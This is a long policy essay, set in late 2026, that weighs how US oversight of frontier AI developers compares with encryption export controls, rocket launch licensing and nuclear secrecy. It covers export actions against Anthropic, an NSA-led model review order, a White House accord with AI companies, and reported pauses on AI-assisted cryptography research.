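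For a hosted service, the argument from *Bernstein* and *Junger* is weaker, because the developer publishes no code. But its customers could claim a right to receive the text the service sends them. Legion made a related argument, that Fable's output is "informational material", which Congress has protected from sanctions under the economic emergency law. Lutnick, however, relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause, although the export regulations exempt widely published software. A company could also argue that the government was punishing it for its opinions. That claim would not depend on whether a model is speech, and EFF had already made it about the Pentagon's sanctions against Anthropic.

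### The controls on intrusion software

Export controls on hacking tools are less well known than those on encryption, but in some ways they are closer to the Fable dispute. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control these tools, after companies had sold them to governments that used them against dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections in order to extract data or make the device run outside instructions. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

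Security researchers objected that they used the same technology for defence. Someone who finds a flaw has to explain how it works so that the manufacturer can fix it, and the explanation may also help an attacker. When BIS proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, researchers warned that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company, or even discuss one with a foreign colleague in the same office. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and agreed to start again. The United States then renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar members, who in December 2017 exempted the technology people exchange when they disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Moussouris, who later reviewed the Amazon report, helped the American delegation negotiate this change.

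BIS's final controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. They include a broad exception that lets companies export to most countries without a licence, with tighter limits on sales to certain governments. Officials kept the control but narrowed it with a general rule that distinguished between uses and buyers. The partial approval of Mythos 5 on 26 June 2026 also favoured trusted defenders, but Lutnick chose them by name. There was no rule that a security company left off his list could use to apply for the same treatment.

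The intrusion-software controls are the natural basis for Rozenshtein's second theory, that a model's answers can be controlled technology. If a hosted model explained to a foreign user how to develop intrusion software, its developer might need a licence for that answer unless an exception applied. The same would apply to any model that could give the answer, including the weaker ones that Anthropic tested against Fable 5.

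## How close is oversight of AI developers to launch licensing?

A rocket company needs federal permission to launch, but Anthropic needed none to release Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days later, officials wanted the model withdrawn and had to use export law. This is the clearest difference between the two industries, though it narrowed during 2026. Officials arranged to test the most capable models before release, and in late June they asked OpenAI to hold one back.

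### Reports, tests and state laws

President Biden imposed the first federal duty on frontier developers in an executive order in October 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, he required any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report this to the Commerce Department, along with who held the weights, how it protected them and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers did not have to wait for an answer, and the order gave officials no power to stop the training or the release. Under a similar rule for space launches, a company would have to tell the government that it was building a rocket, but could build and fly it without permission.

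President Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. The government's agreements to test models before release survived because they were voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the first ones in August 2024 with the federal AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, CAISI has since signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements give CAISI early access to models but no power over their release.

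The binding rules came from the states. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed a lighter one, S.B. 53, and New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. Illinois has since approved a similar bill. Under these laws, large developers must publish a plan for managing severe risks, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and explain how they will reduce the danger. They must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

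No state makes a developer get approval before releasing a model. California and New York do not require an independent evaluation either. Legislators in both states removed that requirement from their bills, though Illinois kept it. CSIS found that modest bills modelled on what companies already did became law, while the strictest ones failed. The White House has nevertheless opposed state regulation, and in December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

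### The order of June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made the administration reconsider. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". That would have been closer to drug approval than to launch licensing. Trump was due to sign a draft order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

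The version Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows 30 days. Agencies first develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators, who will also get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer.

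The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Ten days later Lutnick used one of those laws against Anthropic. The president also gave up little by including the disclaimer because, as Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without an existing or new statute to support it.

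Some readers of the order doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become expected practice, and that developers might not know in advance whether a model would meet a classified threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) welcomed the benchmark because a compulsory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, and the government was now building one. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

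### The framework in use

Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August and met companies to discuss it on 4 August, but did not publish it. The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). By September the large developers had read the rules but most open-source developers had not, and a coalition of left and right wanted them published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) found it unclear which models it covered.

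The secrecy makes errors hard to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances review the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. A launch company, by contrast, can read the casualty limit in the FAA's regulations and work out for itself whether its rocket complies.

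The best-documented case of official influence on a release came before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI said it would offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, instead of releasing them openly as planned. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as organisations that the government had vetted. Sam Altman called the delay "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the public release came at least 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

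There may have been others since. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. But he gives no names or dates, and these models could include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, so it is unclear how much he adds to what was already public.

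### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

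The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

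The companies agreed on a date for hiring auditors but not for finishing the audits. The arrangement partly resembles airliner certification, in which the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. But the FAA still has to approve the aircraft, while no official has to approve anything under the accord. The accord could become important if Congress turned it into law, or if a company broke its promise and faced a case under consumer-protection law.

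### Is there a licence in all but name?

| | Launch licence | Frontier AI model, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory under an act of Congress | Voluntary federal review, compulsory disclosure in some states |
| Who reviews | FAA, after asking the Defense and State Departments | NSA and CAISI |
| What they review | Danger to the public, payload, national security, foreign policy, environment | Cyber capabilities under the June order, wider security risks in CAISI's tests |
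| Standard | Published limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch | Classified benchmark |
| Time allowed | 180 days from a complete application | Up to 30 days of early access |
| Insurance | Compulsory, up to $500 million for claims by outsiders | No requirement |
| Inspectors | FAA can inspect company sites | No general federal right to inspect, auditors hired by the companies |
| If a company refuses | It cannot legally launch | No penalty in the June order, but a risk of export controls |

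A civilian regulator decides whether to license a rocket launch, with advice from the Defense Department, whereas an intelligence agency decides which AI models deserve scrutiny, with advice from civilian officials. The AI review is also narrower than the launch review. A model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon might fall below the June order's threshold, although CAISI could still examine it under a voluntary agreement.

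The missing insurance requirement reflects the deeper problem that nobody can yet calculate the risk. Suppose a regulator applied the FAA's casualty limit to AI and considered only an attack that killed 50 people, near the bottom of the range that state AI laws treat as catastrophic. The developer would have to show that the chance of its model causing the attack was below 0.0001 ÷ 50, or two in a million. Launch companies can estimate such figures from failure rates and the paths of falling debris. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even the cyber or biological capabilities of frontier models, let alone loss of control. Insurers would have the same difficulty setting premiums.

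On paper, then, AI developers have the commercial freedom of launch companies and go through some of the same review, but do not need a licence. Critics across the political spectrum think the paper is misleading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had in effect created compulsory approval, citing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case. No single step amounted to licensing, it argues, but the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to its rival. (Adam Conner wrote both this article and *The Many Open Questions*, so they are not independent assessments.)

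The critics' case is persuasive for the largest companies. A developer can legally refuse the government's request, but Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed how damaging a refusal could be. The public evidence does not show whether any company has released a covered model over the NSA's objections. If one did so without consequences, the critics' case would be much weaker.

Still, "de facto licensing" is an imperfect description, because a licence also protects the company that holds it. A launch company that meets the published conditions can expect permission within a period set by law, and can rely on it until the FAA finds a reason to suspend or revoke it. An AI developer that passes the NSA's test gets no such assurance. Officials reportedly knew about Fable 5 before its release and still ordered Anthropic to restrict it. Developers outside the framework, including many that publish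 open-weight models, appear to need no permission. The system is therefore looser than launch licensing for most of the industry, but in some ways harsher for the few companies it covers.

The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, which began in the early 1980s, is at least as close a precedent as launch licensing, since the June order gives the agency a similar role for AI models. Voluntary review before release is therefore weaker evidence for the commercial space precedent than it first seems. But cryptographers who disagreed with the NSA could publish anyway, and they did not risk losing their income overnight. Nothing in the history of encryption matches the pressure behind the GPT-5.6 delay, and this difference somewhat favours the space precedent. The delay and the action against Anthropic count as one piece of evidence, though, because the action probably did much to cause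 the delay.

### Should there be a real licence?

On 10 June, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5 and two days before Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for binding regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he wanted compulsory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that automates AI research. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Amodei compared this to the rules for cars, airplanes and drugs, but of these only airliners and new drugs need federal approval before sale. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the government can order a recall.

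OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier that also made testing compulsory. CAISI would do the testing but could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. By contrast, it describes Anthropic's proposal as an FAA-style testing regime.

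Amodei has in mind the FAA's system for airliners, which is stricter than launch licensing. He wants officials to judge the product itself against a high safety standard and to be able to withdraw it from everyone, as they can ground a type of aircraft. A launch licence, by contrast, does not depend on whether the rocket works. The risks Amodei lists resemble those in a launch review because they fall mostly on people who never agreed to them. But if Congress adopted his plan, oversight would go further than the commercial space precedent suggested.

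In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed going further by placing evaluators inside the companies, letting the government block risky training, and imposing a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The FAA has no comparable power over rocket construction. The closest parallel is the construction permit that Congress required for nuclear reactors in 1954.

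David Sacks has been the most prominent opponent of these ideas. In August he said that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports his three main objections: models would wait in long queues for approval, China would not accept the same constraints, and strict rules would amount to regulatory capture because Anthropic could comply with them while smaller rivals could not. He also called the November plan regulatory capture.

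The history of launch licensing supports the objection about queues. Some companies spent years in consultations before the FAA's 180-day limit even began, and an AI model may be out of date within months. OpenAI's deadline would prevent such delays, but it would let untested models through whenever CAISI was short of staff. Launch companies responded to slow reviews partly by asking Congress to give the FAA more money, which suggests that they found licensing tolerable if the FAA had time to process applications.

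Kahn responds to the objection about China by saying that Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. This does not answer the objection, because labelling rules do not slow the development of frontier models. A better reply would be that licensing could cover only the few most capable models and take weeks instead of months. The United States could still lose its lead, depending on how far ahead its companies are, which neither side can establish for the next generation of models.

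The charge of regulatory capture is harder to judge. Amodei says Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and spare smaller ones, and many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending. A small company that built a frontier model would lose the exemption when losing it would do the most harm. But the existing framework also favours large companies, because they have been able to read the rules and most open-source developers have not.

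Sacks's objections to licensing are strongest if the alternative is leaving developers alone. By the summer of 2026, the government was no longer leaving at least the leading companies alone, so the practical choice was between a published standard with legal limits and officials' unpublished judgement. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to make that power temporary and require disclosure and court review. Someone who dislikes regulation could support this because it would constrain the government more than the present system does.

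### The government as a customer

The government also influences space companies by buying from them. In 2008, when SpaceX was close to bankruptcy, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion order, about five times what the company said it had spent developing the Falcon 9. Defence contracts for AI are tiny compared with the companies that hold them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn cites. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million on Anthropic in a single year, it would have been about 0.3 per cent of that revenue.

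The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much influence such contracts give the government. It became public in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could have taken its business elsewhere, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. But officials also tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. The designation could also have lost Anthropic business with other defence contractors, and the administration was still defending it in court that summer.

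Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon's favour. In May investors valued it at $965 billion, and its annualised revenue in August was more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. SpaceX could not have grown like this if it had lost NASA's support in 2008. The export order of 12 June affected Anthropic far more than the loss of the Pentagon's favour, because it cut off all the paying customers of its best models. The government's power over AI companies has come mainly from its laws and only slightly from its spending.

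The government also needs the AI companies. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed its limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), and government agencies were among the first institutions to get the model back. The 2025 quarrel between Trump and Musk showed a similar dependence, as each threatened to withhold something the other could not easily replace. The government has more choice in AI because OpenAI, Google and xAI can all supply frontier models, whereas for some space missions it had only SpaceX.

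Government demand could still grow, and officials could use it more deliberately. OpenAI's proposal would make safety requirements a condition of federal purchases. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes companies pitching ideas in August to keep their federal contracts, which suggests that some value the business. But so far the comparison with space is poor. Governments still provide much of the launch industry's revenue, decades after it began, and NASA helped pay for SpaceX's Dragon capsule before it had any other customers. AI companies build their models for businesses and consumers, and the Pentagon has to negotiate the terms on which it may use them.

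## Could the nuclear comparison still turn out to be right?

Private companies still own the leading American AI models and train them without federal permission, so the nuclear comparison, taken strictly, has not held so far. The best evidence for it is reporting from the last weeks of 2026 that the NSA had persuaded three companies to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption.

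### What did the companies find?

Anthropic still published such work openly in the summer of 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), released on 28 July, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an early Mythos model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

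Later discoveries did affect systems in use. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptography. It advised the operators of national security systems, which hold classified information, to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods should withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's public-key encryption if anyone built a large enough one. But in a joint statement with two other federal cyber offices that day, the NSA said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

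Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave their own account on 5 December. They said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly reported them to the government, and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. Both companies restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

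Nobody has said officially which algorithms are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outside experts' guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the target might be 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of public-key cryptography. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people.

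Cryptographers call a system broken once someone finds an attack that takes much less work than it should, even if nobody could carry it out. The best general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new method needed only 2¹⁰⁰ (an invented figure), it would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine performing 88 billion steps a second, the speed of EFF's code-breaker in 1998, would still need about 460 billion years. A million such machines would need 460,000 years. The companies could therefore have found a serious weakness without endangering anyone's bank account, though a further improvement of the same size would be alarming.

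### What do only anonymous sources report?

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, citing people familiar with the matter. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed the request. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted the two companies to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

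Reuters went further on 7 December in a story carried by Geo News, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said that Google had also paused, in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The sources also described rules that the NSA was considering and had already shared with the companies:

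- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings from AI-assisted code-breaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not establish whether these measures would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The companies have said publicly that they already do something like the third measure.

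VandeHei is less certain that every company stopped. He reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, but it is unclear whether all of them agreed. He says the private talks began in the summer, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause, and even cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The nearest thing to a confirmation came from Sam Altman, who said in a podcast released the next day that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to settle how companies do such work and "who sees what when". His remark is good evidence that officials have real influence over the research,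 but it does not establish that they ordered anyone to stop.

### Is this voluntary review or secrecy from birth?

When the dispute of 1977–81 ended, cryptographers could choose whether to send their papers to the NSA and were free to ignore its advice. Atomic information, by contrast, was secret from the moment it existed. The arrangement with the AI companies falls between the two.

| | Voluntary review, from the early 1980s | AI companies, late 2026 | Restricted Data, 1946 |
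|---|---|---|---|
| Where most results arise | Universities and private firms | A few AI companies | Government facilities |
| When officials step in | After an author has written a paper | After a discovery, and reportedly before further research | As soon as the information exists |
| Who can work with the results | Anyone | Staff with restricted access, and reportedly a small team | People the FBI has investigated |
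| Who decides on publication | The author | The companies, in close consultation with officials | The Atomic Energy Commission |
| Penalty for ignoring officials | None | None known | Prison or, in the worst cases, death |

Ordinary security practice explains much of the middle column. Researchers who find a flaw in a product commonly tell the manufacturer first and publish the details after it has had time to fix the problem. The companies have described their conduct similarly, saying that early discovery gives defenders time to act. If they publish their methods once the important systems have moved to new cryptography, this practice will be enough to explain the delay without the nuclear comparison.

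A pause in research is harder to explain this way, because it stops researchers from finding further weaknesses at all. It also goes beyond the voluntary review, in which the NSA saw only finished papers. The closest nuclear parallel is from 1940, when American physicists voluntarily withheld their fission papers before there were any formal controls. A defender of the nuclear comparison could reasonably say that AI cryptography has reached a similar stage.

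The evidence for the pause, however, is weaker than the evidence for ordinary disclosure, and the pause may have been narrow. On 30 November, in the second month of the pause if Reuters' source is right, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The company may have finished the work earlier, or the request may not have covered it. NIST (2026), the federal agency that sets civilian cryptographic standards, assessed the research and said it remained confident in those standards. A rule like the one for atomic data would have kept the whole subject secret until officials released it, including results that threatened nobody. Anthropic has instead published attacks on systems nobody uses and withheld those on systems people depend on, which is roughly what a careful university would do.

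Clearances would be a much bigger change. According to the story in Geo News, the government often requires them for private employees who do sensitive work on its behalf, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and then lose the right to read it. A physicist who produces Restricted Data at home is in the same position.

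This outcome faces a legal obstacle. Under President Obama's 2009 classification order, officials can classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone produced it for the government. A weakness that a company found with its own money and model does not obviously qualify. But if the small team worked under an NSA contract, officials could classify its results from the start under ordinary rules. The government could then get much of the effect of a "born classified" law at the leading companies without asking Congress for one, although a mathematician with no contract would remain free to publish.

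Several developments would show that policy had moved from voluntary review to secrecy from creation:

- Congress or an agency makes the NSA's proposals binding and sets a penalty for refusing.
- The rules cover people who have no government money or contract, such as a university mathematician using an open-weight model.
- New findings count as secret before any official has examined them.
- Researchers cannot publish over the NSA's objection, and have no independent body to appeal to.
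- The government prosecutes someone, or gets an injunction, over a discovery made privately.

Automatic secrecy for private discoveries would settle the question in favor of the nuclear comparison, because that rule distinguished atomic information from other military secrets. Binding clearances alone would be strong evidence of a move in that direction, but publication could still be decided case by case. It would be evidence against such a move if the companies published their methods in 2027, or if an outsider defied the NSA's wishes by publishing a similar attack and faced no consequences.

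### How much would secret cryptography show about AI?

If the NSA gets everything on the reported list, the government would control one use of AI, in a field where it has wanted secrecy since the 1940s. Altman called encryption a special case. Someone in 2019 who expected AI to follow the encryption precedent would not have been surprised if the NSA tried to control code-breaking research, since Admiral Inman had tried that forty years earlier.

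That person would have been surprised by how readily the companies seem to have agreed. In 1977 the engineers' society went ahead with its symposium despite a threat of prosecution. In 2026 three of the most valuable companies in the world reportedly stopped work because an agency asked them to. They had seen the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 in June, and they may also have agreed that the work was dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the NSA was 80 per cent likely to make the request under either precedent, but that the companies were 60 per cent likely to agree under the nuclear precedent and 30 per cent likely under the encryption one. The request then favours neither precedent, and the companies' agreement favours the nuclear one by 2 to 1. That is some evidence for the nuclear precedent, but far too little to outweigh the private ownership of the models.

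The agreement may not last. Wallerstein thought voluntary review suited cryptography in 1982 because the field was tiny and one agency understood it. The same is true of AI code-breaking as long as only a few American companies can do it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources noted that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

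Nuclear history gives Soghoian some support. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, points out in Asterisk that the knowledge of how to build a bomb did not stay secret for long. A 1949 American intelligence report predicted that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. Other countries went without the bomb partly because enriched uranium and plutonium were hard to get, but mostly because they decided not to build one. A mathematical idea requires no such materials, but turning one into a working attack may take a great deal of computing power, which the chip controls can make harder to get.

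Secrecy can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and took this as a sign of a secret weapons programme. The NSA had a similar problem in December, when it had to tell people which systems to replace and Valsorda used that guidance to guess what the companies had found.

Still, Soghoian's argument is better against a permanent monopoly than against a delay. Officials do not need to keep a weakness secret for ever if everyone is moving to systems that lack it. A delay of a few months might protect many banks and networks. But the benefit would come from keeping existing findings away from thieves. Stopping the companies from looking for more weaknesses is risky, because China might find one that the United States has not thought to fix.

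The proposed first look is contentious because the NSA's two jobs make a newly discovered weakness both a danger and an opportunity. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the latest weaknesses, and argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether to keep such weaknesses secret. He says the government's process for deciding when to disclose security flaws leans towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

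In this case the NSA told people to replace the vulnerable systems, which suggests it did not mainly want to exploit them. But replacing a system protects only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and American agencies presumably do the same. Officials may therefore want to keep the methods of breaking the old encryption secret long after the systems are replaced, which would resemble the atomic regime more than ordinary disclosure.

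### What about the models that officials held back?

VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. This seems to offer broader support for the nuclear comparison, since it concerns whole AI systems and not just code-breaking, but he attributes the NSA's role to its expertise. He thinks no other federal agency has the staff and skill to test the top models for dangerous abilities and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. He also thinks the agency's hidden work almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the AI task force.

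If all this is right, officials have more power over releases than the published rules suggest. But licensing agencies also have the power to reject a company's product. The Atomic Energy Commission of 1946 had no need to reject private reactors because nobody could own one. Support for the nuclear precedent would have to come from what happened to the rejected models. If the government had taken the weights, or reserved a model for its own use while the developer lost control of it, that would be a real step towards the 1946 system. In the one well-documented case, Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos 5, and the White House's limits cut off parts of the NSA from the model.

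Officials have described the relationship as cooperation. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Clayton as saying that companies must act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". A government that relies on promises from private owners would talk this way. But Clayton may also be politely describing something closer to command, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference while the reviews stay secret.

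### Does state control simply come late?

A defender of the nuclear comparison can accept all of this and still argue that December 2026 is too early to judge. On this view, governments leave a technology in private hands until it becomes powerful enough to decide wars, then take over quickly. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people liked the idea.

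He argued that AI would improve fast enough to frighten officials, who would realise that it could give one country a decisive military advantage. They would also discover that the companies could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies. Since no government would leave such a weapon to a start-up, the national security agencies would step in, late and clumsily, as governments had with Covid. The leading researchers would then work at a secure site.

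| What Aschenbrenner expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials become seriously alarmed around 2026 or 2027 | Yes, especially over cyberattacks and cryptography |
| Companies join a national effort more or less voluntarily | Partly, through testing agreements and the September accord |
| Leading researchers move to a secure site | No, though the NSA reportedly wants a small cryptography team |
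| A government project exists by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due, with no public sign of one |

This is a respectable record for a forecast from 2024. He correctly predicted that the security agencies would become involved, partly out of concern about theft by China. But other precedents also imply government alarm and voluntary cooperation, so these successes are weak evidence that the last row will come true.

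How much the absence of a takeover should count against the forecast depends on when the forecaster expected one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone in 2024 gave a 30 per cent chance of a takeover by the end of 2028, made up of 5 per cent before December 2026 and 25 per cent afterwards. Since no takeover happened in the first period, the chance is now 25 ÷ 95, or about 26 per cent. If they had put 20 of the 30 points before December 2026, the chance would now be 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5 per cent. Aschenbrenner's forecast resembles the first case, so the events of 2024–2026 barely count against it. But choosing a late date makes the end of 2028 a firm deadline, and a defender who moves it again should count that as a failure.

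Even if the forecast comes true, it may not show that the nuclear precedent was the right one. Aschenbrenner suggested that the companies might work with the government as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does with the Pentagon, and did not insist on literal nationalisation. Defence contractors own many of their factories and sell to other customers, unlike the companies that ran atomic plants after 1946. A joint AI project would fit the nuclear precedent in the strict sense only if the government owned the main computing centres and the model weights.

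The timing argument also reverses the order of events in nuclear history, because governments controlled nuclear technology before a private industry developed. No government waited for private firms to build a successful nuclear industry and then took it over.

The American examples of that come from other industries, and the railways are a better precedent for late state control than nuclear weapons. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, after the country had entered the First World War, and their owners got them back in 1920. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. These cases suggest that a takeover of AI companies is possible in a major war, that it might be temporary, and that a president would be in a much stronger legal position if Congress had authorized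 it.

Robichaud makes a more useful version of the argument about timing in Asterisk, describing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as more signal than barrier in its early years. Governments tightened the international system over three decades, after shocks such as India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. After India's test, for example, supplier countries listed the items they would export only under international inspection. So weak rules on AI in 2026 are a poor guide to the rules that might follow a disaster. But after each shock governments strengthened inspection and export control, and none of the shocks led Washington to take back the civilian reactors it had let private companies own.

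Robichaud also gives a reason to distrust forecasts that assume governments will act whenever they have the motive and ability. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed that every country able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, because most governments that could have built a bomb decided it was not worth it. The US government may likewise acquire both a motive and the legal power to take over the AI companies and still decide against it, particularly if it can get what it wants with a letter or a telephone call.

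The main weakness of Aschenbrenner's forecast is that the government may be able to direct AI companies without owning them. He assumed that a government which took AI seriously would need its own project. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best models within hours of receiving a government letter, and in the autumn three companies reportedly stopped a line of research at the government's request. A government with that much influence has less reason to buy the companies. It might still want ownership if it thought a foreign spy was likely to steal their model weights, or if a company refused an order during a crisis.

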